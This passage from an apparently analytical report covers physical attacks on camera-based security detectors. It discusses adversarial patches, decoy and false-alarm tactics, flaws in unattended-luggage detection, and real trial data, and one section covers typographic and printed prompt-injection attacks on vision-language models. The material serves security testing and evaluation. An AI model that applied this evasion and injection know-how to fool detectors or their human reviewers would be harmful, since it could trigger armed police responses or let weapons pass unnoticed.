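Attackers can design one pattern against several detectors at once, hoping it will also fool others. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *MVPatch*, did this with five YOLO models while also making the pattern resemble a chosen picture, then tested it on Faster R-CNN, YOLOv5 and SSD. They report better transfer between detectors than earlier methods achieved. However, targeting several detectors makes the pattern less effective against each one. When Xu and colleagues designed a shirt against both YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, its success rate against YOLOv2 in simulation dropped from 74% to 60% or 53%, depending on how they balanced the two.

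Yan and colleagues claim that TriPatch transfers strongly between detectors, and AP fell below 45% in every pairing. But their text and their table's headings disagree about which axis shows the detector used to compute the patch and which shows the detector under attack, so the results for particular pairs are unreliable. They also say their attacker has no knowledge of the target, which doesn't fit the results where the patch was computed on the same detector it attacked.

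### A cardboard box and some somersaults

An intruder can evade a detector without any of this mathematics by doing something absent from its training data. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, tells the best-known example in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). He heard it from Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a person detector on a squad of Marines walking about. On the seventh day they put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to touch it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another dressed as a fir tree.

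In the toy detector, a computed pattern adds evidence that no person is present but leaves the evidence from the rest of the body, whereas a plain disguise such as a cardboard box removes evidence of a person. If the box covers 80 of the 100 cells and contributes nothing itself, the other 20 supply 4 points, far below the threshold. The Marines' somersaults hid nothing, but they put heads and limbs in positions that a detector trained on walking people had not learned to recognize. The Marines did not need access to the detector's weights, and transfer was not an issue, since any detector with the same gap in its training might make the same mistake. The drawback is that a moving cardboard box looks absurd to anyone nearby, while someone in a patterned sweater can walk normally through a crowd.

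The story shows that at least one person detector, trained in one particular way, missed people who used no technology. That is enough to refute a claim that evading a detector takes expertise, and it gives testers a simple idea to try. It isn't enough to estimate how often such tricks work. Even if the eight attempts had been independent, eight successes would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as about 69%. They were hardly independent, since the Marines knew one another and faced one machine on one day. People also retell a story like this because it is funny and the detector failed, while trials in which the box didn't work are not retold.

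Scharre's account also lacks a control. Xu and colleagues counted a frame only when the detector found someone in normal clothes, and Wu and colleagues photographed people without a pattern at every location. Scharre doesn't say how often the Marines' detector would have found the same eight men walking upright across the same ground. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the result was due to the disguises and how much to a prototype with six days of training.

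## Objects, pictures and printed words that trigger a false threat or a wrong label

Some attacks make a detector report a threat that isn't there, or label a harmless object as a weapon. The Marines' cardboard box caused the opposite error by making a detector miss people in plain view. Causing a false alarm is in one respect easier than hiding, because an intruder has to stay undetected for a whole visit, while an attacker who wants a false alarm needs only one mistake that lasts long enough to pass the system's checks.

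### Why a detector accepts a picture or a toy

An ordinary camera records the colour and brightness of light arriving from each direction, but not how far away a surface is, what an object is made of, or whether the object can fire a bullet. So a detector that works from the camera's image can use only an object's outline, surface texture and surroundings.

The image doesn't directly show an object's size either. For a simple camera,

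width in the image = *F* × real width ÷ distance

where *F* depends on the lens and the sensor. If the picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of 90 degrees, *F* is 960 pixels. A 20 cm pistol ten metres away is then about 19 pixels wide, and so is a 10 cm toy five metres away. A life-size photograph of the pistol, facing the camera at ten metres, also comes out at 19 pixels. A detector may learn some sense of scale from the hand beside the object, but that doesn't help with a life-size replica.

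Training doesn't necessarily stop a detector from mistaking a toy or a poster for a gun. The guns in a training set are flat photographs, and the detector learns whatever separates pictures labelled "handgun" from the rest. If the rest include no toys or posters, training never penalises the detector for responding to features that a toy and a gun share. A depth sensor would show that a poster is flat, but school gun detection software typically runs on the cameras a school already has.

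Distance removes most of the remaining detail. At 15 metres, the pistol is about 13 pixels wide and a 15 cm phone about 10. Handguns in surveillance footage are typically very small, often partly out of view, and hard to tell from other small objects, according to *CCTV-Gun* (Yellapragada, Li and colleagues, 2023), a collection of surveillance images for testing handgun detectors.

Detectors can also learn to rely on an object's surroundings. *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (2017) reports that in most of its model's false alarms, the model had treated a white background as part of a pistol. Most of the training pictures showed pistols against white backgrounds.

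### Stickers that produce a stop sign

The earlier toy detector, with its threshold of 12, shows how a computed pattern can trigger a detection when no one is there. A bare wall scores about 0. An attacker who knows the weights can print a sticker that scores the maximum of 0.8 per cell, compared with 0.2 for an ordinary person. If the sticker covers 16 cells, it scores 12.8, as much as 64 cells of a real person, and the detector reports a person.

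In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) tested what they called a creation attack, using a sticker designed to make YOLOv2 report a stop sign on a surface that had none. YOLOv2 divides an image into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes per cell, 1,805 in all. For each box, it outputs a confidence that the box contains an object and a probability for each of 80 classes. In this experiment, it kept a box if the confidence multiplied by the highest class probability was at least 0.1.

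The attackers' program first changed the sticker's pixels to raise the detector's confidence that some box held an object. Once that confidence passed 0.2, the program worked on raising the probability of "stop sign" instead. The detector multiplies the two numbers to score a box, so it keeps a box with a confidence of 0.2 if the stop-sign probability is 0.6 (a score of 0.12) but discards it if the probability is 0.4 (a score of 0.08). Throughout, the program placed the sticker at random positions in the picture so that the attack would not depend on one position.

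Eykholt and colleagues put several copies of their creation sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within ten feet (about three metres). YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video, whereas their stickers on a real stop sign hid it in 85% of frames indoors. They attribute the weaker result to having spent much less time on the creation attack and averaged over fewer conditions, and they call it preliminary. Creation seems as though it should be easier than hiding, because the attacker needs only one of the 1,805 boxes to score highly and doesn't have to suppress all the boxes around an object. The team ran their hiding videos through a second detector, Faster R-CNN, but report no such test for the creation stickers.

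These percentages are hard to apply to a security camera. A threshold of 0.1 makes the attack much easier. Dumitru and Spînu's weapon detector needs a score of 0.7 before it alerts an operator, so a sticker that only just passes 0.1 would have no effect on it. But a sticker on a wall can stay in view for a long time. If a system required five detections in a row, and the sticker worked in 25% of frames with each frame independent of the last, the first run of five would come after about 55 seconds on average at 25 frames per second. Real frames from a fixed camera are nearly identical rather than independent, so the sticker would probably work for long stretches or hardly at all. Eykholt and colleagues note that real systems usually act on a majority of predictions. A majority rule would have accepted the stop signs in their best video but not in their worst.

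### A turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* describes the best-known case of a harmless object being mislabelled as a weapon. The researchers changed only the surface colours of a 3D turtle model. They used expectation over transformation to find colours that raised the average score for "rifle" across random viewpoints, lighting, camera noise and colour 3D-printing errors.

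The researchers then printed the turtle and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. InceptionV3, a standard image classifier, labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled a printed turtle with ordinary colours correctly every time. It labelled a baseball with a computed surface an espresso in 59 photographs, gave another wrong label in 31, and labelled it correctly in 10. The researchers had picked "rifle" and "espresso" at random, so the result didn't depend on any resemblance between a turtle and a gun. In simulation, the success rate averaged 83% across 200 pairings of an object with a target label, but varied widely.

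The experiment shows that surface colour can outweigh shape in a trained network's classification, from almost any viewing angle. It is weaker evidence about security cameras, because the attackers had full access to the network, InceptionV3, which is a classifier. A detector must first locate an object, whatever its size and position in the image, and may report none. Eykholt and colleagues left for future work a physical pattern that changes a detector's label but keeps its bounding box, though others had shown such attacks digitally.

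Neither experiment used a gun detector or a surveillance camera, and both are old. Newer detectors may behave differently, but hiding patterns still worked on YOLOv9 in Yan and colleagues' tests, so there is little reason to expect that the problem has been fixed.

### Toys, phones and poses

An attacker who only wants an alarm may not need a computed pattern, because gun detectors already confuse ordinary objects with guns. The 2017 handgun study gives some of the few published counts of such errors. Its model, which classified one small window of the image at a time, at first produced 191 false positives on the test images and missed 272 weapons. After the researchers narrowed the task to pistols and built a new training set that included hands holding other things, such as phones and pens, false positives fell to 11.

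The new model, trained on look-alikes, still missed 206 pistols, and the study's reported precision (89.9%) and recall (32.2%) imply that it found only 98. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model rarely reporting a pistol, and some from the narrower task. The researchers were disappointed with the result. Dumitru and Spînu also trained a modern detector on look-alikes and got far better figures.

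This remedy is limited when the object is a replica gun. With enough pixels, a detector can learn to tell a phone from a pistol because their outlines differ, but a good replica has the outline, colour and size of the real weapon. Training the detector to reject replicas will probably make it reject some real guns as well, and few schools would accept that trade-off.

Suppliers generally leave it to people to tell real guns from toys and replicas. ZeroEyes (2026) reports in a press release that its system alerted staff at a Californian school network to a student with a plastic water gun, and presents this as a case where the alert did not have to lead to a police response. In another release, ZeroEyes writes that its reviewers can inform police if a weapon is an airsoft or BB gun. Both accounts come from the vendor and give no figures for how often reviewers are right. They do show that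 toys and replicas trigger the software in practice, and that the company counts this as a benefit. An attacker with a replica can therefore expect the software to flag it, but then has to deceive a human reviewer.

A person's pose can also add to the resemblance. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020) reports that most gun detectors had used only the object's appearance, and it adds the positions of the person's limbs as a second source of evidence. The combination did better than appearance alone on every dataset tested. It could find a gun that was too dark or distant to recognise by itself, and it ignored gun-like shapes that weren't in anyone's hand. The study still names phones, keys and wallets as likely causes of false alarms. Pose evidence might also make deliberate deception easier, since someone who holds a broom like a rifle supplies the right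 pose as well as a long thin object. This is an inference that the study's published conclusions don't address.

People also take up such poses by accident. The pupil whose crisp packet caused the false alarm at Kenwood High School told reporters he had held it with "two hands and one finger out", according to Campus Security Today's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn’t the Perfect Solution* (2025).

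### The clarinet lockdown

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes' software, which was scanning camera feeds at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, flagged a clarinet as a gun as a pupil carried it along a hallway. Reason's *Brickbat* (2025) reports that human reviewers confirmed the threat and alerted the police. The school went into a "Code Red" lockdown and officers rushed there.

The fullest account comes from a police report that News 6, a local television station, obtained the following week. According to the station's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025), the boy held the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle" and wore camouflage and a tactical vest, apparently as a costume for a themed dress-up day. Dispatchers then told the responding officers that further review of the school's camera footage suggested the suspected weapon was an instrument.

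Two groups of people looked at images of the same boy from the same cameras and came to opposite conclusions. The second group may have had more video, a better angle or more time, but News 6 doesn't say what either group saw. The costume may have influenced the reviewers, but it is less clear whether it influenced the software, which ZeroEyes says it trained to detect only guns. A network can still pick up cues from around an object, as the white backgrounds showed.

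Reports differ on whether the pupil was posing. On the day of the alert, the school district said he had held the clarinet like a rifle, according to News 6's *Student holding instrument like a gun prompts automated system* (2025). The principal's letter to families said he had held it "as if it were a weapon". The letter attributed the alert to an automated system and did not mention the costume or the human reviewers. Jacobs described a student "carrying" a clarinet. The OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025), an incident entry with AI-generated text, calls the alert a malfunction, and its summary does not mention a pose. The News 6 articles include no explanation from the pupil.

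The police and the district describe how he held the clarinet in the same way, so he probably did hold it that way. He may have done so without thinking, or he may have been playing a soldier for his classmates. It would have been a false-threat attack only if he meant to fool the camera, and no one alleges that in these accounts.

People also disagree about whether the system failed. The superintendent told a parent, Kylee Ciullo, that it had worked as intended. Ciullo agreed, and complained that the community was joking about tubas because nobody had told them about the costume. VOLT AI, a competitor of ZeroEyes, reports in its blog post *AI Weapon Detection Mistakes* that ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo doesn't consider the alert an error and would rather be wrong than miss a real threat.

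The alert was false under any of these accounts, since there was no weapon and no threat. The pose and the costume explain why it happened, and they make the incident poor evidence that the software reacts to ordinary clarinets. "Worked as intended" is a fair description if the district accepts occasional lockdowns in exchange for catching more guns. Jacobs reports that the district pays $250,000 for the service but gave no figures on how many alerts had proved real, so outsiders can't judge whether that trade-off is reasonable.

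### Words that a vision-language model reads

A conventional gun detector processes the word "rifle" on a sheet of paper as a row of dark strokes, with no connection to the class of the same name. Attackers can use printed words when a security system adds a vision-language model to check alerts or describe what a camera shows.

Many of these models build on CLIP, a network trained to place pictures and their captions close together in one mathematical space. A photograph of a dog is therefore near the word "dog", and so is a photograph of a sheet of paper with "dog" written on it. If someone tapes that paper to a clock, the writing moves the whole picture away from "clock" in this space. Researchers call this a typographic attack, and it requires no computation or access to the model.

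*SCAM* (2025) is a dataset for measuring how much a misleading word in a scene lowers a model's accuracy. Its makers photographed objects alongside such words, then made one copy of each picture without the word and another with the word added digitally. In one example, the model must label a clock shown with the word "taxi" as either "clock" or "taxi". Because only the word differs between the versions, it must cause any fall in accuracy. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, gives the average fall as 26% across 99 models. Digital words lowered accuracy as much as real ones, so testers can run this kind of test without printing anything.

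The attack may be weaker in use than that example suggests, because the model had only two answers to choose from and one was the attacker's word. *SCAM* also found that models with larger language components were harder to mislead. The most capable models of 2026 may therefore do better than the average, but a product that has to check many cameras within seconds may well run a small model.

Later work has moved from single pictures to devices that act on camera images. SceneTAP uses a language model to choose wording and a position that look natural in a scene. Its text still worked after the researchers printed it and photographed the result, according to *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). The same paper says that many earlier attacks depend on a particular task, question or model and fail when physical conditions change. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown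 Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes CHAI, an attack that uses text in the scene to change what a robot does, and examines text that makes a robot's model reason for too long. Such a delay would matter in a gun alert that should reach the police within seconds. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) studied printed instructions aimed at smart glasses and found that defences reduced the attacks' success, whether they worked on the incoming image or on the model's internal representation of it.

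None of these tests used surveillance video, and there seems to be no published experiment that put printed words in front of a surveillance camera and measured the effect on an alarm. Two studies come close. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) includes misleading text laid over video frames, but the attacker adds it digitally, and the videos come from general question-answering benchmarks. *FrameShield* (2025) used surveillance footage from UCF-Crime and ShanghaiTech to attack two systems that use language models to find unusual events. The attackers tried to make one of the systems report a collision between two cars in ordinary videos, and report that everything was normal in videos of real incidents. They altered the pixels of the frames over 1,000 calculated steps, which requires access to the video file, so the results are little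 evidence of what a person could do with a sheet of paper.

Distance would limit such a person, because on the camera described earlier, handwriting 2 cm tall is about two pixels high at ten metres, far too small to read. The model can read larger lettering, but so can a human reviewer, who is likely to find it odd. The risk is greatest where a vision-language model dismisses alerts without a person seeing them, because text could then lead it to reject a true detection as well as to confirm a false one.

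### What an attacker gains from false alarms

A false alarm can bring armed police to a place or person the attacker chooses. This effect is well documented, in Oviedo and elsewhere. VOLT AI writes that a high school in Clute, Texas, locked down in 2023 after ZeroEyes' system wrongly identified someone as carrying a rifle. Nobody is known to have set out to fool the detector in these cases, so the risk of deliberate use is inferred from accidents. That inference is a small step because, as with the katana at Cannes, an attacker's intent would not change the image. A hoax phone call achieves much the same with less effort, but a detector alert adds a picture and, if the reviewer is also deceived, a trained person's confirmation.

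Eykholt and colleagues suggested that creation stickers could be used against road-sign detectors for denial of service, which means overloading a system until it no longer does its job. They didn't test the idea. For a security team, the equivalent is alarm flooding. Suppose a reviewer needs half a minute per alert, and so can clear 120 an hour, but 150 arrive. The backlog grows by 30 an hour, and after four hours a real alert would wait an hour behind 120 others. Even under RATP's 30-second limit on repeat alerts, a permanently fooled camera could send 120 an hour, enough to occupy that reviewer fully. Staff would soon recognise the repeated picture and could switch off alerts from that camera, but they would then get none for real events there.

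Alarms have overloaded reviewers even without an attacker, as in the trial at the Cannes festival. A long run of false alarms plausibly makes a reviewer more likely to dismiss a real one, but neither the Cannes figures nor the school incidents measure this effect.

False alarms can also lead staff to change the system in the attacker's favour. French operators raised thresholds to reduce their workload. Education Week (2023) reports that in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, where Chromebooks and umbrellas set off schools' walk-through scanners, students learned to hand frequently flagged items to staff before walking through. This made the queues manageable, and it is safe as long as staff examine the items. If they don't, nobody checks the objects that are hardest for the software to distinguish from weapons.

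There is no known case of someone triggering false alarms to provoke such a change, but an attacker could gain a lot from it. In the hypothetical camera network described earlier, moving from the middle threshold to the high one raises the share of guns the system misses from 5% to 20%. An attacker who brought that about would be four times as likely to carry a gun past the cameras unnoticed, without wearing a pattern or hiding anything.

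## How unattended-item detectors work and how staged items mislead them

A gun detector can in principle work from a single frame, but an unattended-item detector has to watch for longer, because a suitcase on a station floor looks the same whether its owner has left the building or is buying a coffee just out of view. The software has to find an object that is new to the scene, check that it has stopped moving, recognise it as luggage, look for an owner and wait. It raises an alarm if it finds no owner, although the owner may be nearby but outside the camera's view.

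### From an empty scene to an alarm

The classical method starts with background subtraction. *Real-Time Deep Learning Method for Abandoned Luggage Detection in Video* (Smeureanu and Ionescu, 2018) describes a full system of this kind. The program keeps an estimate of the empty scene and subtracts it from each new frame. The pixels that differ form the foreground mask. The program then removes specks from the mask and fills small holes.

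The foreground mask covers everything that isn't part of the empty scene, including people walking through it. To find what is moving, the program subtracts frames that are five apart. At 25 frames per second, that is a fifth of a second, long enough for a walking person to shift. The program then removes the moving areas from the mask, which leaves objects that are new and still. In the researchers' example, these were a metro train, a suitcase and two people standing. The program draws a box around each object and follows it from frame to frame, treating two boxes as the same object if their intersection over union is above 0.5.

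Two neural networks then classify each still object. The first checks whether the picture contains luggage, which should eliminate the train. If there is luggage, the second checks whether anyone is with it, using a picture twice as high and three times as wide as the original box. This second network was trained on pictures of bags with and without people next to them, and it doesn't identify a bag's owner. If the extra width is split evenly, the picture of a suitcase 50 cm wide includes another 50 cm on either side. An owner standing a metre to one side is outside the picture, so the bag looks abandoned. A stranger who stops right beside the bag looks like its owner.

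The program runs the networks on every tenth frame, smooths the scores over about a second and takes a majority vote over the time it has followed the object. Smeureanu and Ionescu do not describe a minimum waiting time. A system in a station needs one, because travellers constantly put bags down for a moment. The Comité d'évaluation gives the example of an alert for a suitcase with nobody beside it for a minute.

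### How an item fades before the timer runs out

The stored background can't stay fixed, because daylight changes and staff move furniture. A common solution is to blend a little of each new frame into it:

new background = (1 − *a*) × old background + *a* × current frame

Here *a* is a small number called the learning rate. The drawback is that an item left in place slowly becomes part of the background. If it differs from the floor by *D* grey levels at first, the difference after *n* frames is *D* × (1 − *a*)ⁿ. Suppose *D* is 100, the program ignores differences below 30, and the camera records 25 frames per second. With a learning rate of 0.001, the item disappears from the foreground mask after about 1,200 frames, or 48 seconds, before a one-minute timer runs out. With a learning rate of 0.0001, it disappears after about eight minutes.

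Crowds make this worse. Suppose the timer restarts whenever somebody comes close to the bag, and that people pass at random, one every *m* seconds on average. The average wait until the bag has been alone for *T* seconds in a row is then *m* × (e^(*T*/*m*) − 1). For a timer of 60 seconds, this gives:

| Average time between passers-by | Average wait for the alarm |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 1.7 minutes |
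| 30 seconds | 3.2 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 67 minutes |

In the busiest case, even at the slower learning rate, the software would usually start treating the bag as part of the background long before the timer finished, so it would raise no alarm. These figures are invented, but they fit what the French committee saw. The software in the Olympic trial mostly detected personal bags correctly when the area around them was completely empty, which is unusual in a station or outside a stadium.

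Designers can stop the background from updating wherever the program has found a still object. A bag then can't fade into the background, but neither can a newly installed bench, which may keep triggering alarms until someone resets the background. Smeureanu and Ionescu mention other methods that combine a short-term and a long-term background. The short-term one absorbs a new object quickly and the long-term one slowly, so a pixel that matches only the short-term background probably belongs to something that arrived recently and stopped. The object still disappears once the long-term background has absorbed it too. Designers could also make the timer ignore people who walk past, but they would then have to choose how long someone must stay near a bag to count as its owner.

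### Scores on public test videos

Researchers compare these methods on public collections of videos in which people leave bags behind. The i-LIDS collection, released for a 2007 conference challenge, has one video each for the near, middle and far parts of the camera's view. PETS 2006 has seven scenarios, each filmed by four cameras, with luggage ranging from a briefcase to a carrier for ski gear. Smeureanu and Ionescu used these and two other collections, but took only one camera's view from PETS 2006. Their 14 videos total 42,869 frames, or less than half an hour at 25 frames per second.

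They tested three versions of their system. The first had only the luggage network, and the second added the network that looks for people nearby. The third had both networks and also trained them on artificial pictures of each scene, made by pasting bags, and people with bags, onto its empty background. In the table, precision is the share of detections that were correct, and recall is the share of frames with an abandoned bag in which the system reported one.

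| Videos | Luggage network only: precision / recall | With the check for people | With scene-specific training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-LIDS | 60% / 61% | 98% / 52% | 97% / 67% |
| PETS 2006 | 68% / 70% | 83% / 70% | 96% / 84% |
| PETS 2007 | 65% / 99.6% | 69% / 99.6% | 97% / 99.6% |
| All four collections | 70% / 76% | 87% / 74% | 97% / 85% |

The check for people removed nearly all the false detections on i-LIDS but also lowered recall from 61% to 52%, so it must have rejected some abandoned bags. Scene-specific training more than made up for this loss.

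A precision of 97% is weak evidence of how a system would perform in a station. The score counts frames, and a bag left for two minutes supplies 3,000 nearly identical ones. A recall of 67% on three videos could mean that the system found every bag late or that it missed one altogether. This frame-level scoring also counted a detection as correct if the frame contained an abandoned bag anywhere, even if the system had drawn its box around something else. A stricter score that required some overlap with the bag gave almost the same results for the final version. Above all, the videos come from collections made to show abandoned bags, which are far rarer in ordinary footage.

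### What trained detectors and tracking change

A newer system can replace background subtraction with a trained detector, such as a YOLO model, that finds suitcases and people directly in each frame. It doesn't need a picture of the empty scene, so a bag can't fade into the background, and a puddle is less likely to become a candidate. But the detector finds only the classes it was trained on. If it was trained on suitcases, it may miss a cardboard box, which background subtraction would pick up as readily as a suitcase, although a later classifier might discard the box. A trained detector could also be vulnerable to computed patterns like those that hide people.

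Tracking can improve the search for an owner. The software gives each person and bag a number and follows them. It can then record who put the bag down and start the timer when that person walks away, no matter who else passes. This fails if the tracker loses the owner behind a crowd or swaps two people's numbers.

SNCF has tried software that links a bag to its owner, in a European project called PREVENT PCP. The public notice for the trial, quoted in a complaint by the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2024), said the aim was to associate an abandoned bag quickly with its owner and to understand the owner's intention. The notice also said that SNCF would use the alerts only afterwards, to calculate performance, and that the trial would process no biometric data. In a separate note on a transport bill, La Quadrature du Net (2024) explains that such software recognises a person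 by a combination of features such as clothing, height, build, skin colour and accessories. The group considers this illegal. Relying on these features also makes the method less reliable when people dress alike or someone takes off a coat.

A vision-language model could take over the last check before an alert reaches a person. It might recognise a mop bucket as cleaning equipment, or detect that a man on a nearby bench has his hand on the suitcase. But it would use the same camera image as the rest of the system, so it couldn't detect an owner outside the frame, and words on a label or sign might mislead it.

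### What happened at the Olympics

The French trial around the 2024 Games provides the best public figures on how these detectors perform in working stations. The software had gone through laboratory tests before the state awarded the contract, but the committee found that results on site differed from those in the laboratory, partly because the operators' cameras stood in different positions and the training images didn't cover every setting. For abandoned objects, it called the results very uneven. The two transport operators recorded the following alerts during the Olympics:

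| | SNCF | RATP |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts for abandoned objects | 270 | 193 |
| Technically false | 168 (62%) | 151 (78%) |
| Technically correct | 102 | 42 |
| Relevant to operations | 21 | 2 |

The last row isn't a fair comparison, because each operator set its own criteria for relevance. SNCF judged relevance by the kind of object. A bucket, a broom or a post was irrelevant because staff could see that nothing was hidden inside, while a suitcase, an opaque bin bag or a gas cylinder might need checking. By that rule, 81 of its 102 correct alerts were irrelevant because they were for maintenance equipment.

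Intrusion alerts were much more accurate than abandoned-object alerts. About a quarter of SNCF's intrusion alerts were false over the whole trial, and about a fifth of RATP's were false during the Olympics. To identify an intrusion, the software only has to detect a person in the wrong place, which the camera can show directly. The Paris police didn't use abandoned-object detection because they saw little value in it on the street, and the Cannes film festival received no useful abandoned-object alerts. The software's alerts led SNCF to send staff out four times during the Olympics and Paralympics, once for an abandoned object and three times for intrusions.

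Commercial software may arrange its steps differently from Smeureanu and Ionescu's, but most of the errors in the committee's report fit one of them:

- Finding what is new in the scene: the software reported puddles, shadows and reflections, which accounted for 35 of SNCF's false alerts. At the Gare du Nord, staff had added furniture for the Games after the calibration, and heavy rain left puddles.
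- Recognising luggage: it mistook benches, signs, bins and cleaning machines for abandoned objects. Station furniture caused 94 of SNCF's false alerts. The software also reported people who were sitting or standing still, notably homeless people, which the committee considered more serious.
- Finding the owner: it overlooked owners who were outside the frame, sitting down, partly hidden behind their luggage, or dressed in a colour close to that of the floor or wall.
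- Deciding whether a bag is alone: it failed to report some abandoned bags because another person had come close. The software couldn't identify people, so it had no way to tell a stranger from the owner.

Perspective probably adds to the errors about who owns a bag. The committee explains that a person on a platform can seem to be on the track, because their head and torso overlap the rails in the flat image. Similarly, someone several metres behind a bag can appear right beside it.

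Operators could adjust the settings, but the software didn't learn from its errors during the trial. So SNCF's staff could mark the same cleaning machine as a false alarm many times without making the next alert less likely. The committee also regretted that operators couldn't pause the analysis on a camera themselves when something kept triggering alerts.

The committee's list of causes doesn't include items fading into the background. The problem may still have occurred, because fading causes misses, and the operators rarely measured those. SNCF reviewed the incidents that staff had reported to its command post and found none that the software should have caught on the cameras and dates in question. However, this check can reveal a miss only if a person noticed the bag and reported it. The staged abandonments that the committee had asked for would have revealed misses directly, because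 the testers would have known when and where each bag was left.

### Weapons in the same trial

Only Cannes tested gun detection. Wintics, the main supplier in the French trial, had chosen not to develop it because the company didn't think its software was good enough, and the interior ministry did not require it in the national contract. At later events in the town, the Videtics software detected soldiers' weapons, which it had missed at the festival, and children's toy pistols. The operators saw both as progress.

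### A longer trial without a newer evaluation

The trial was due to end in March 2025. Parliament first extended it to the end of 2027, as Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* reports, and then, in a law of 18 August 2026, to the end of 2030. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that the law also allows the software to be used around public buildings and other sites at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, for up to three months at a time, renewable while the threat lasts. According to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale* (2026), lawyers were still waiting in early October for the list of sites.

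Politicians disagreed about what the trial had shown. In the Senate debate, Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie, who had reviewed the trial with Françoise Dumont in *Rapport d'information* (2025), said the software was uneven on abandoned objects and didn't work on weapons. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called it indispensable and said it had proved itself in several uses. Both claims are compatible with the committee's figures, since intrusion detection worked fairly well. In the Assemblée nationale, the Ecologist group argued that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software works, and tried to keep the 2027 end date. No official evaluation from 2026 seems to be public, and La Quadrature du Net asks whether the committee will continue under the new law. The case for using these detectors to find abandoned bags at more sites therefore still depends on the 2024 results, which were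 poor.

### The trial at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) ran a smaller trial at Willesden Green Underground station from October 2022 to September 2023. TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* describes software that analysed video from the station's existing analogue cameras, which were about 20 years old, and sent alerts to supervisors. It covered 11 use cases, from fare evasion to people on the track. The "unattended items" category included bags, packages and animals off the lead.

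The software raised 76 alerts for unattended items, out of more than 44,000 alerts of all kinds. TfL calls the results promising and says that staff investigated further when needed. The total includes the team's own simulations, which the review doesn't separate from real bags. Supervisors could mark an alert as invalid, as valid but needing no action, or as valid and needing action. The review doesn't give these counts for unattended items, so it doesn't show how many of those alerts were correct, and the trial can't be compared with the French one.

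The six weapon alerts don't give a detection rate either, because the number of attempts is missing. They probably came from tests in which a police firearms officer carried a handgun and a machete through the station outside operating hours, since TfL says there were no reported weapon incidents. TfL was pleased with the test results, given the poor image quality.

TfL's team did more than the French operators to look for missed incidents. It staged events before launching each type of alert and checked recordings for incidents the software had overlooked. For fare evasion, it used the missed incidents to retrain the software, and the number of alerts rose sharply. But the staged events were also used as training material. A system trained on a colleague leaving a bag in the ticket hall may be better at detecting the same colleague repeating the exercise than an unfamiliar bag in another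 corner.

Technical failures can also cause misses. A few days after one set of alerts went live, the team noticed that expected alerts weren't reaching the dashboard, and the supplier traced the problem to a faulty graphics processor. Until someone notices a failure like this, the dashboard looks the same as it would if the station were quiet. Using the dashboard was also voluntary, and supervisors responded to just over 60% of the alerts that did reach them. After some took hours or days to respond, the team set the system to acknowledge alerts automatically after an hour, so an alert for a bag could be recorded as acknowledged when nobody had looked at it.

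### Which errors a decoy could provoke

Neither the two trials nor Smeureanu and Ionescu tested attempts to fool the software. As with gun detectors, the evidence for this risk comes from accidental errors, most of which involve ordinary objects and people. The table pairs each error with a check that a security team could run.

| Error that someone could provoke | Step that fails | Check that would reveal it |
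|---|---|---|
| False alarm from an object that resembles luggage | Recognising luggage | Put the station's own equipment in view and count the alerts |
| False alarms after a change to the scene | Background model | Compare the stored background with the current view after every change of layout |
| False alarm for a bag whose owner is nearby | Finding the owner | Look at a neighbouring camera before sending anyone |
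| Miss because a stranger seems to be the owner | Finding the owner | Stage an abandonment with a second tester standing nearby |
| Miss because a crowd hides the bag or restarts the timer | Tracking and timer | Stage abandonments at quiet and busy hours and compare the delays |
| Miss because the item fades | Background model | Leave a test bag in place beyond the timer and check that an alarm follows |

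Live alerts reveal little about misses, so the last three checks require staff to leave test bags.

An ordinary empty suitcase is the simplest decoy. If someone leaves one on a platform and walks away, the detector correctly reports an unattended bag. Better training won't prevent these alarms, because an empty suitcase looks the same as a dangerous one on camera. Staff can find out what happened only by examining the bag or tracing the person who left it through the recordings. Several such incidents at the same place would suggest a deliberate campaign more clearly than any single image could.

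Staff may respond to repeated alarms by switching a detector off, not just by raising its threshold. At Willesden Green, the litter detector was very accurate, but it reported so many newspapers and paper cups that frustrated staff had TfL disable it. Night supervisors also asked TfL to turn off every alert except the one for people on the track outside operating hours, because they felt they already knew who was in the station. A person with a supply of cheap bags might similarly lead staff to disable unattended-item alerts, so a record of who disables an alert, for which cameras and for how long, is a useful safeguard against decoys.

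## Shaped objects in X-rayed luggage

Printed patterns don't work on an X-ray scanner, because ink barely shows up in its images. In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can use an object's shape instead. They describe their work as the first study of physical attacks on detectors of prohibited items in X-ray images.

### How an X-ray image forms

A scanner sends X-rays through a bag and measures how much reaches the other side. For a narrow beam of one energy crossing one material,

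*I* = *I*₀ exp(−*μx*)

*I*₀ is the X-ray intensity entering the material, *I* is the intensity leaving it, and *x* is the material's thickness. The attenuation coefficient *μ* depends on the material's density and atomic composition. If *μ* is 0.5 per centimetre, a slab 2 cm thick lets through exp(−1), or 37%, of the X-rays, and a slab 4 cm thick lets through 14%.

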